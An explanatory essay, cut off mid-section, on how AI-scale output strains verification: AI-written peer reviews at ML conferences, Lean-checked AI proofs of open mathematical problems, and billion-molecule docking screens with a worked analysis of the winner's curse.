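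AAAI responded to its own surge in submissions by recruiting a larger program committee. Its 2026 conference received more than 30,000 initial submissions, about twice the number for 2025, and sent 22,977 to full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the committee had over 28,000 members, nearly three times as many as the year before. Because the committee grew faster than submissions, the average member's workload should not have risen, but a committee that nearly triples in a year probably includes many inexperienced reviewers. AAAI's program chairs admitted they were worried when submissions passed 30,000, because at that scale one small failure could have made the process unmanageable.

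The conference also triages submissions. In the first phase, each paper gets a small number of reviews, and if they are negative enough, AAAI rejects it without letting the authors reply. The remaining papers get more reviewers, and their authors can respond. This saves reviewing time for better papers, but authors rejected in the first phase can't correct reviewers who misread their work.

Between 2025 and 2026, submissions to ICLR rose by 68 percent, while the number of reviewers rose by 18 percent, from 18,325 to 21,674, according to ICLR's fact sheet. Each paper still received about four reviews, so the average load rose from about 2.4 reviews per reviewer to 3.5. But ICLR doubled the number of area chairs, the senior researchers who read the reviews and recommend a decision, so each handled slightly fewer papers than before.

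ICLR will need about 68,000 reviewers to give 60,000 papers four reviews each, if reviewers do as many as they did in 2026. It has tried to make the number of reviewers grow with the number of papers by requiring authors to review. Each paper must normally have a qualified author who reviews at least three others, and anyone with three or more papers must review at least six, according to 机器之心's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), a Chinese news report on this year's reviews. Three reviews nearly replace the four that a single paper needs, but a researcher with 20 papers has to write only six reviews while those papers need about 80, though co-authors may make up some of the difference.

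The new maximum for any author is also twenty papers. This will affect few people, because fewer than 0.2 percent of authors exceeded that number in 2026. A stricter rule allows each person to appear on only one paper that has no author qualified to review. Such papers made up about 20 percent of submissions in 2026, and those that reached full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers from committee members. Authors can avoid the stricter rule by adding a qualified colleague who did none of the work, and ICLR's chairs acknowledge this incentive. arXiv's monthly limit has a similar loophole. If the informal count is right, submissions tripled despite both rules.

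### How many reviews AI writes

At ICLR 2026 the average reviewer had five papers to review in two weeks, according to Slashdot, and a chatbot can draft a plausible review in a minute. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University became suspicious when his reviewers were unusually wordy and asked for odd statistical analyses. He offered a reward to anyone who scanned the conference for AI-generated text. Max Spero, who runs the detection company Pangram Labs, replied the next day.

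According to daily.dev's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*, Pangram scanned 75,800 reviews and 19,490 papers. It classed 21 percent of the reviews as fully AI-generated, compared with 1 percent of the papers. More than half of the reviews showed some sign of AI use, and 9 percent of the papers contained more than 50 percent AI text.

Detectors like Pangram's are usually classifiers trained on passages by people and passages by language models to distinguish the two by their wording. The classifier estimates how likely it is that a model wrote a new passage. This estimate doesn't show whether the reviewer or the model did the thinking. A review may get the same score whether the reviewer studied the paper for a day and had a chatbot turn the notes into prose, or never opened the paper and had the chatbot write the whole review.

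Pangram sells its software and benefits from the publicity of a striking result at a famous conference. ICLR ran two detectors of its own and called the accuracy of such systems "far from perfect", without giving an error rate. Still, false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the 21 percent. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of human reviews, at most about 760 of the 15,900 flagged reviews would be mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent, nearly a quarter of the flagged reviews could be mistakes, but the true share of AI-generated reviews would still be about 17 percent. The estimate for the whole conference can therefore be roughly right even if the error rate is too high to punish any one reviewer fairly.

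ICLR allowed for this by notifying area chairs only of reviews that both detectors classed as entirely AI-generated, and by asking them to treat the result as one aspect of a review's quality. Requiring two detectors to agree sharply reduces false alarms if their mistakes are unrelated. If each wrongly flags 2 percent of human reviews, both will wrongly flag only 0.04 percent. Detectors trained on similar text will share more of their mistakes, so the reduction will be smaller.

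Reviewers' own admissions suggest that breaking conference rules on language models is a real problem. ICML 2026, with more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, randomly barred some reviewers from using language models and let others use them in limited ways. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that in an anonymous survey, 22.5 percent of respondents under the ban admitted using a model anyway. Among respondents under the looser policy, 36.5 percent admitted at least one prohibited use. Only 1,486 people answered the survey, and rule-breakers may have been less willing to respond.

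The choice of policy had almost no effect on papers' scores, final decisions or reviewers' confidence, although reviews under the looser policy were 5.5 to 7 percent longer. The experiment compared the two policies more than it compared reviewing with and without AI, because many reviewers under the ban used AI and some under the looser policy presumably did not. The results therefore do not show that AI use itself has no effect.

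For 2027, ICLR lets reviewers use language models if they disclose it. A reviewer who has a model write or edit any part of a review must submit an assessment written independently beforehand and the full record of the exchange with the model. ICLR may reject all of a reviewer's own papers if their reviews are poor or contain invented claims. The rule makes it riskier to have a model write the whole review, but someone has to read the records to enforce it, and a dishonest reviewer can use a model without disclosing it.

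When the first reviews came out in November 2026, authors complained about them online. Jiaxin Pei of the University of Texas at Austin, quoted by 机器之心, thinks AI reviewers cannot tell a limitation from a fatal flaw. A model can list a hundred limitations of even the best paper ever written. Another researcher suggested asking whether fixing a problem would change the paper's main conclusion. If it wouldn't, the problem is not a good reason to reject the paper.

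### The human baseline

Human reviewers also set a low standard for consistency. NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly split the reviewers into two committees and had both judge 170 of the 1,678 submissions, as they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that could be compared, or 25.9 percent.

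NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with about 10 percent of its submissions. This time the committees disagreed on 23 percent. That may sound low, but most papers are rejected, so even committees that decided at random would often agree. With an acceptance rate of 22.7 percent, the chance that one random committee accepts a paper and the other rejects it is

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35 percent.

The real committees were therefore closer to random choice than to full agreement. They disagreed on 23 percent of papers, split about evenly between the two directions, so each committee accepted about 11.5 percent of all papers against the other's judgement. That is about half of the 22.7 percent it accepted in total. Borderline papers caused much of the disagreement, and without them it fell to 16 percent.

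NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, to 9,122 submissions, and its decisions did not become less consistent. Growth alone evidently doesn't ruin peer review if the number of reviewers keeps up. But neither experiment covers the much faster growth since 2023 or the arrival of AI-written reviews. Both also measure agreement rather than accuracy, and two committees can agree on a wrong decision.

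AI reviewers vary too. A University of Auckland study generated nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers and had models score the same paper ten times. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave identical scores for only 56.5 percent of papers, according to Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*. That standard is demanding, because a model that returned its usual score 94 percent of the time, independently on each run, would give ten identical scores for only about 54 percent of papers. The result doesn't show that the model is less consistent than people, and it is hard to compare with the human figures, which concern decisions by whole committees.

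### Trials of AI assistance

The best controlled trial tested AI feedback on human reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025 to receive private feedback. Five language-model calls generated the feedback, which targeted vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Two calls drafted suggestions, a third merged them, a fourth removed wrong or petty ones, and the fifth put the rest in a standard format. The feedback cost about 50 cents per review, and reviewers could ignore it.

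Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 percent of those in the control group. Two AI researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. Those cases came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure applies to the people the tool helped most. Authors wrote replies about 6 percent longer when their reviewer had been selected for feedback. Acceptance rates were 32.3 percent for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

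The tool mostly found vagueness in reviews. It seldom corrected a reviewer who had misunderstood the paper, because its designers required certainty and a quotation of the relevant passage before it could do so. It made reviews more useful to authors but did not enable reviewers to handle more papers, because every reviewer still had to read the paper and some spent extra time revising their reviews.

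AAAI 2026 went further and gave every paper in full review an additional review written entirely by AI. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. It produced all 22,977 reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

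Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses, each about one review. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones at identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher at raising points they had not considered. They also thought AI reviews dwelt more on minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. In written comments, respondents most often complained about the AI's poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

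The comparison probably makes the AI reviews look better than they were. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members, and they may resent a human reviewer who recommended rejection, whereas the AI made no recommendation. Almost half of the committee members who responded agreed that the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, while 14 percent disagreed. Only 13.8 percent said it had changed their view of the paper. Since every paper got an AI review, there was no control group for testing whether the reviews improved decisions. AAAI has nevertheless kept one AI review per paper in the first phase for 2027.

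In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. A model asked once for a review caught 43 percent of them, and the full system caught 64 percent. The full system did best on correctness, at 76 percent, and worst on significance, at 45 percent, which agrees with the complaints in the survey. The test didn't count false alarms. It also didn't include human reviewers, so it can't show whether they would have found more errors than the system.

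Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors feedback before they submit. It divides a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the difficult ones and then combines the findings. Jayaram and colleagues tested it on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. The errors had all led to corrections or retractions. The tool found 26 of the 29. A single call to the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16.

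This is an impressive result on a small sample, from the company that built the tool. The errors were already public, so the model may have encountered some of them in training. The test also didn't measure false alarms, which someone has to investigate. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that lists 10 possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10 percent chance of finding a critical one. Ten readings would give a 65 percent chance of finding it at least once, but a person would have to check about 100 suggestions.

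Authors who tried an earlier version were mostly pleased. At ICML, 35.4 percent of those who answered the survey said the tool had found gaps in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, and 31 percent ran new experiments because of it. But only 64.8 percent considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual. At the Symposium on Theory of Computing, where the mathematics is harder, the figure was 55.8 percent. One of the tool's most common faults was rejecting valid arguments. An author can usually recognise this quickly, but an area chair who knows the paper less well might believe the tool.

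*Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR offered the tool to authors for a week in September 2026 and kept the results from reviewers. This is the easiest use to defend, because authors can judge the advice and have a reason to act on it. However, Jayaram and colleagues warn that removing the obvious flaws from a weak paper makes it look stronger, so reviewers have to look harder to find what is wrong with it.

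### Errors that authors and reviewers share

AI can produce enough reviews. At AAAI's price, one review for each of 60,000 papers would cost less than $60,000. If these replaced human reviews, the work would shift to area chairs, who would have to decide which of the many criticisms matter. ICLR had about 12 papers per area chair in 2026 and would need about 5,000 area chairs to keep that ratio at 60,000 papers. Long reviews full of minor complaints would slow the area chairs down.

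Liu and Tan's case for AI-assisted review depends on the reviews being accurate as well as plentiful. Accuracy is harder to achieve when authors use AI too, because the authors' and reviewers' models may share blind spots, as Catalini and colleagues warn. Suppose 1,000 papers each contain one serious error, and that models find 64 percent of such errors, as AAAI's system did in its test. If all authors check their papers with a model and fix what it finds, 360 errors remain. A reviewing model with unrelated blind spots would find about 230 of these, leaving 130. A reviewing model with identical blind spots would find none, so all 360 flawed papers would receive reviews reporting no serious errors, although far fewer papers would be flawed than before the authors' checks.

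Human reviewers who use the same chatbot create a similar problem. If the reviews that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated had been spread at random, about 20 percent of papers with four reviews would have received at least two of them. An area chair who sees the same criticism in two reviews may take it as independent confirmation, even if one model wrote both.

The tests so far offer some reassurance about how closely models' blind spots overlap. Google's tool missed only three of the 29 errors, so it must have found at least 10 of the 13 that the single call to Gemini missed. Both used the same underlying model, so most of the single call's misses came from too little effort or poor organisation, and a more thorough review with the same model could correct them.

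Pangram's data also gives no sign that AI reviewers favour AI-written papers. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), scores in reviews that Pangram classed as AI-generated were about a point higher for fully human-written papers than for fully AI-generated ones. But the AI-generated papers may have been worse, and a reviewer can give a low score without noticing the most serious error.

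Neither AAAI's test nor Google's covers the most worrying case, in which a model makes an unintentional mistake and a similar model reviews the result. People made the errors in Google's test, while a model deliberately inserted those in AAAI's. Models may be better at detecting the kinds of errors they insert deliberately than the kinds they make by accident. A better test would collect AI-written papers in which experts later found errors, then compare how often the model that wrote each paper and models from other companies detect them.

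Human reviewers' mistakes are partly random, so a good paper that one committee rejects may succeed with another. If every conference used the same model, a paper that it misjudged would meet the same objection each time. A method of deliberately misleading the model could likewise work at every conference. Jayaram and colleagues also worry that AI reviewers with similar views could narrow scientific debate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, found that AI reviewers favour prestigious institutions and give way to confident replies that offer no evidence.

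The risk is smaller when the check relies on something outside the model, as computer-checked proofs do. ICLR 2026 used software to extract the references from each paper and look them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. A model that invents a plausible title may fail to flag it when reviewing the paper, but the title still won't be in the databases. The software also flagged genuine references, such as papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated, so ICLR rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had examined it.

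## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

Mathematics has come closest to checking work as fast as AI produces it, because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct without relying on a reader's opinion. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on hundreds of open problems, written by an unreleased model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems, 42 percent of which have a complete computer-checked proof. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

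Human referees cannot work at that speed. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the corrected argument was more than 500 pages long. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a computer confirmed it only in November 2026.

### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians write ordinary proofs for each other and skip steps that a colleague can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, and each is basic enough for a program to check. Lean, the system behind most of the 2026 results, is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its users need to trust only the kernel, a small program that applies a fixed set of logical rules. A language model may suggest the steps, but they count only if the kernel accepts them.

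Here is a complete Lean proof that if *p* and *q* are both true, then *q* and *p* are both true:

`theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`

The statement comes before the `:=` sign and the proof comes after it. The statement introduces two propositions, *p* and *q*, and a proof *h* of "*p* and *q*", then sets "*q* and *p*" as the goal. The proof joins the right half of *h*, which proves *q*, and the left half, which proves *p*, in that order. If the author forgets to swap the halves, the kernel rejects the theorem because it contains a proof of *p* where a proof of *q* is required.

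A long proof contains a huge number of such steps, but a computer can check them without taking up weeks of a referee's time. Many computers can check different proofs at once, so a backlog is easy to clear. The false-positive rate is close to zero, so the accepted proofs stay sound even when most submissions are bad.

Authors can still leave gaps in a Lean proof by writing `sorry` in place of a missing step or adding an unproved assumption as an axiom, but software can search for both. The company noze checked the release described in its *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* this way and found that the ten main files contained no `sorry` and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The release also included files for rechecking the proofs with an independent kernel, which guards against a bug in Lean's own kernel.

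### Formal proofs in days

Until recently, writing the formal version of a proof took experts a great deal of tedious work. The Hirsch conjecture shows how much this has changed. It concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that, on a polytope with *n* faces in *d* dimensions, someone can get from any corner to any other by walking along at most *n* − *d* edges. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, and three edges are enough.

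Francisco Santos announced a counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture on 10 May 2010, as he recounts on his page *The Hirsch conjecture*. It needed about 5 percent more steps than the conjecture allows, according to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Almost 13 years later, Allamigeon, Canu and Strub (2023) verified the counterexample with the proof assistant Coq in *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture*. There was little urgency, since a leading journal had already published Santos's paper.

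The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was a weaker claim, that some polynomial in *n* and *d* always limits the number of steps. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading an online collaboration in 2010 that failed to settle it. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof by one of its models. The proof constructs polytopes whose longest walks outgrow every polynomial. It passed a check in Lean, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026), but no referee had read it by then.

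Formal checking was even faster for the local smoothing conjecture. Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than in the worst case. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that an OpenAI model found a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026 and that a Lean version followed the next day. OpenAI then consulted outside experts about how to share the result, which took longer than the formal check, and published it on 26 October.

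AI is also checking proofs that have already been published. In September, Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing some 13 million lines of code, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. The company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that in the process Axiom found 96 errors that journals had missed, in 47 papers. All the errors were minor and correctable.

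### What Lean leaves to people

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person still has to judge whether that statement is the conjecture named in the paper's title. If it isn't, as noze points out, Lean gives no error message, because the proof is a valid proof of a different theorem.

The mistake can be hard to spot because formal definitions sometimes differ from ordinary ones. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean will therefore prove that 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3 instead of the usual 2. A formal statement that overlooks this rule can be easier to prove than the intended theorem, or false.

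Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anyone who knows Lean can compare one line of code with that sentence and leave the kernel to check the 13 million lines of proof. In advanced geometry, the statement may depend on hundreds of definitions, and few people know both the subject and Lean well enough to judge them. On 10 October, four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

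A paper can also claim more than its formal version covers. On 4 December, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth space with the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere must also have the same smooth structure, meaning the same rules for doing calculus on it. One exception disproves it, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many exceptions. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" on the project could easily assume the check covers this stronger claim too.

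Lean doesn't test whether a result is new. The news site AIChief recounts that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but it had only found solutions that others had already published. A checker wouldn't reject any of them for that. Lean also doesn't test whether a proof credits earlier ideas. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the mathematician Melanie Wood, who recognised very similar ideas in earlier work that the AI had not credited. She would call that malpractice in a human author who knew of the work.

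People also have to judge whether a result matters and whether anyone understands it, because the kernel checks the swap of *p* and *q* by the same rules as the Hirsch disproof. In October OpenAI released a Lean-checked disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic problem in logic takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard, and researchers now have to work out which of those problems have faster solutions. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, are leading that work with Ryan Williams. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such experts shepherds and describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

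### Proofs without a formal version

If 42 percent of the 372 problems had complete Lean proofs, about 216 did not. Quanta Magazine puts the share with formal proofs lower, at about a third. OpenAI's repository warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as Fortnow (2026) notes in *OpenAI Math Collection*. By 10 October there had been three withdrawals and 14 repairs across the whole release, affecting under 5 percent of the problems. Repairs are common in difficult mathematics, but four days is too short for experts to have found every error.

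*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) shows how quickly expectations about computer-checked proofs have shifted. OpenAI gave two proofs that the conjecture is false, but only the first has a Lean version. The second uses a method that Morrison helped invent, and Morrison responded half-jokingly to its lack of a Lean file: "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison has since posted a plan for formalizing the second proof and invited other people to use their AI systems to work on parts of it.

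Google's case studies from earlier in 2026 rely much more on human experts. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used Gemini models to work on open problems, mostly in theoretical computer science. The models proposed arguments and checked them repeatedly, and then human experts verified the results. The paper runs to almost 150 pages, and each section's authors take responsibility only for that section. A referee would need expertise in a dozen subjects to check all of it.

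In one case, the model reviewed a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough, and it found a fatal flaw that the initial human review had missed. The paper's definition required a property to hold perfectly, but its construction guaranteed the property only statistically, which leaves room for rare exceptions. Researchers had prompted the model to write a review, check its findings for errors it had invented, and refine them. If someone had first formalized the paper, Lean would have caught the same flaw without such prompting, because it does not accept a proof of the weaker property where the argument needs the stronger one.

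Woodruff and colleagues warn of "an impending crisis in peer review" as the bottleneck shifts, and name formal verification as a future direction. By autumn, AI systems were formalizing major results in days, which makes that remedy more realistic than when the paper was written. Formal verification can check only correctness, which is one part of a referee's job.

### How mathematicians are handling the volume

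Mathematicians began by recommending how AI companies should release proofs. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. Its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), ask companies to formalize proofs as far as possible, search the literature for earlier ideas, and disclose how many comparable problems their models failed to solve. If nobody yet understands a proof, they also ask the company to help pay for the work of understanding it and to let mathematicians decide how to do that work.

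OpenAI consulted the group before its October release and followed some of its advice. It published statistics on attempted problems, and Leech and colleagues count 372 successes in about 4,000 attempts. But it released prompts for only ten of the proofs, and it used its own GitHub repository although the group had asked for one that no AI company controls.

Volunteers are now clarifying proofs and adding missing citations in OpenAI's manuscripts through a community project that Terence Tao announced in October, according to Torres (2026), in *No. 031*. Torres also reports that the Simons Foundation started a $15 million programme to help mathematicians adapt, with Anthropic and OpenAI among its funders. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes a public site where mathematicians could discuss, correct and eventually validate AI proofs.

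Journals have not agreed on a common approach. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants them to require detailed accounts of how authors used AI. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, urges them to decide what work they value and start rewarding it immediately. Thirty-two mathematicians met for two days in October and left the topic of publication to a later summit. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends using formal proof to supplement existing practice, and says that neither formal nor AI checking replaces an author's responsibility for a paper. It also recommends giving mathematicians credit for making verified AI proofs readable.

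Journals could require a Lean file with every AI-generated proof. The author would then do most of the work of checking correctness, and referees could spend their time on the theorem's statement, novelty and importance. This seems reasonable to ask of a company that can formalize a proof overnight, but it would be harder on a mathematician who lacks access to the best models or works in a field whose basic definitions nobody has yet put into Lean.

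### Why the method doesn't transfer to drugs and buildings

Checking a formal proof takes little work because the claim is specified exactly and the check requires no experiment. The proof checker's kernel can compare the proof with the statement without interpreting either, using only what is in the file. Ma, whose plan for mapping a paper's claims borrows from formal mathematics, accepts that other sciences have no equivalent of a formal proof.

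A drug regulator can define some of its goals exactly, such as a higher survival rate after two years. But it has to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks across many outcomes, some of them rare or unexpected. Nobody can derive a new molecule's effect on patients from accepted axioms. Lean could confirm that a trial's statistics follow from its data, but not that the researchers recorded the results correctly.

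Building plans are closer to mathematical proofs, because software can check a drawing against a building code's numerical rules, such as a minimum corridor width. Other rules still need an official's judgement. The safety of the finished building also depends on the soil, the materials and the builders' work, which someone has to inspect on site.

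## Screening billions of molecules by computer

Drug researchers have no equivalent of a proof checker, so they start with quick estimates and then run laboratory tests on the molecules that look best. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and changing what it does. Docking software estimates how well a molecule would fit a given protein, even if nobody has made the molecule yet.

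In 2016 researchers could choose from about 3.5 million candidate molecules that suppliers had in stock. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) reports that the number on offer had since passed 29 billion. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was close to 100 billion by July 2026, and that suppliers could make more than 4 trillion others that they have not listed individually. The number grew because suppliers worked out which molecules they could make to order by combining some 200,000 chemical building blocks, and AI contributed little.

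Docking triages molecules rather than validating them, because the people who propose the molecules also run the software. The molecules are tested in the laboratory, which usually has room for only a few dozen from each screen.

### From catalogue to laboratory

A docking program needs a three-dimensional structure of the protein. It places a molecule in one of the protein's pockets, in hundreds or thousands of positions and a few hundred shapes, and scores each arrangement. The score combines the estimated attraction and repulsion between the atoms with the energy it takes to strip water from the molecule as it enters the pocket. The program keeps the best score and moves on to the next molecule.

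Docking has to be fast to screen billions of molecules. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026) docked 1.6 billion molecules in 86 hours on 1,500 processors, or about 0.3 seconds of processor time per molecule. That speed requires shortcuts. According to *Ten quick tips to perform meaningful and reproducible molecular docking calculations*, docking scores often leave out entropy, which includes the freedom of movement that a molecule loses when it binds, and some programs ignore the surrounding water.

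In their largest screen, Rachman and colleagues looked for molecules that bind to the CB2 receptor, a protein involved in pain and inflammation.

| Stage | Molecules |
|---|---|
| Docked | 2.6 billion |
| Left after score and other filters | 75,003 |
| Groups of similar molecules | 4,839 |
| Chosen by eye and ordered | 327 |
| Successfully made and tested | 290 |
| Some binding in a first test | 89 |
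| Strong enough binding to count as a hit | 49 |

The laboratory tested one in nine million of the docked molecules, and 17 percent of those were hits, meaning they had a K<sub>i</sub> of 15 micromolar or less. K<sub>i</sub> is roughly the concentration at which a molecule occupies half of the protein's binding sites, so a lower number means stronger binding.

Laboratory tests can mislead too. In a smaller screen against the same receptor, eight of 34 molecules seemed to bind, but two of the eight were clumping into particles that interfere with this kind of test.

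### The winner's curse

A screen that picks the top scorer favours good molecules, but it also favours molecules whose scores are too high by luck. A short derivation shows how much each contributes. Let *S* be a molecule's score and *T* its true value, both measured in standard deviations above the average molecule. Suppose both follow a normal distribution, the usual bell curve, and have a correlation of *r*, where 1 means that the score ranks molecules perfectly and 0 means that it is useless. Then

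*T* = *r* × *S* + *e*,

where the error *e* averages zero, doesn't depend on *S* and has a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).

The screen selects the molecule with the highest *S* out of *N*. Because *e* doesn't depend on *S*, it still averages zero for that molecule, so

expected true value of the top scorer = *r* × *M*(*N*),

where *M*(*N*) is the average size of the largest of *N* random draws from the bell curve.

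| Candidates | Top score, *M*(*N*) | True value if *r* = 0.5 | True value if *r* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 2.43 | 3.65 |
| 1 billion | 6.09 | 3.04 | 4.57 |

If the correlation between score and true value is 0.5, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the top scorer's expected true value from about 1.6 to 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Raising the correlation to 0.75 also gives 2.4, with only a thousand candidates. At a correlation of 0.5, going from a million candidates to a billion adds only another 0.6.

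The gap between the top score and that molecule's true value is called the winner's curse. With a thousand candidates, a chemist who took the scores at face value would expect a molecule at 3.24 and get one at 1.62, on average. With a million, the chemist would expect 4.86 and get 2.43. The larger screen finds a better molecule, but its top score overstates the true value by more. Multiplying every score by *r* would correct the chemist's expectations without changing which molecule comes first.

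These figures assume that errors also follow a bell curve, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Real programs have flaws that give a few molecules unrealistically good scores. Suppose this happens to one molecule in 100,000, and that these molecules always outscore the rest but are no better than average. If the correlation between score and true value is 0.5 for all the others, the top scorer's expected true value rises at first as more molecules are screened, then falls sharply toward the average.

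| Candidates | Chance that the top scorer is an error | Its expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.60 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1.74 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.81 |
| 1 million | almost 100% | about 0 |

In a screen of a million candidates, the top-ranked molecule is no better than one picked at random. Ordinary errors make a larger screen less useful than it appears, but rare, large errors can make its results worse than those of a small screen.

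### Errors at the top of the list

Lyu and colleagues found this pattern in real libraries. They docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, then compared random subsets of increasing size, starting at 100,000 molecules. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in library size, with no sign of levelling off.

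The very best scores improved faster than that, but because of modelling errors rather than an unusually good fit to the receptors. Some molecules were in strained shapes that a real molecule would seldom adopt, and others had the wrong electrical charges on their atoms. When 1.3 billion molecules were docked against a receptor called σ2, more than 98 percent of the top 100 were in the wrong tautomer, meaning the software had put a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. These artefacts almost disappeared below the top 100,000.

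Programmers can fix each flaw once they know about it, but the artefacts are too rare to show up in the small trial runs that precede a large screen. The artefacts also differ between proteins, so fixes made after one screen may not help with a screen against another protein.

Lyu and colleagues therefore suggest choosing test molecules from further down the list as well as from the top. In their example, 0.001 percent of molecules are artefacts that rank above everything else, so there are 10 in a library of a million and 10,000 in a library of a billion. A laboratory that tests the top 100 would waste 10 tests with the smaller library and all 100 with the larger one. If it took 20 molecules from the top 100, 20 from the next 900, and so on down to rank one million, 40 of its 100 choices from the larger library would be genuine candidates. In more realistic simulations, this method cut the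 share of artefacts among molecules chosen from large libraries from 100 percent to between 25 and 50 percent.

The drawback is that some of the chosen molecules have lower scores. This may matter little, because hit rates levelled off among the best-scoring molecules in the two receptors for which researchers had tested molecules across the whole range of scores. Mailhot and colleagues give a narrower guideline from three earlier screens, in which hit rates were highest around the top one in 100,000 and artefacts began to appear within the top one in a million. In a library of a billion, that suggests skipping roughly the first 1,000 molecules and concentrating on the next 9,000.

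Spreading the choices does not reduce the ordinary errors that keep *r* low. Lyu and colleagues say these errors are still a problem for docking, and they occur throughout the list.

### Do bigger libraries produce more hits?

Better scores are useful only if more of the molecules bind in the laboratory. The main evidence comes from screens against AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin-like antibiotics. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared a screen of 99 million molecules, which had led to 44 laboratory tests, with one of 1.7 billion, which led to 1,521. The table also includes the later AmpC screen by Mailhot and colleagues and the CB2 screens by Rachman and colleagues.

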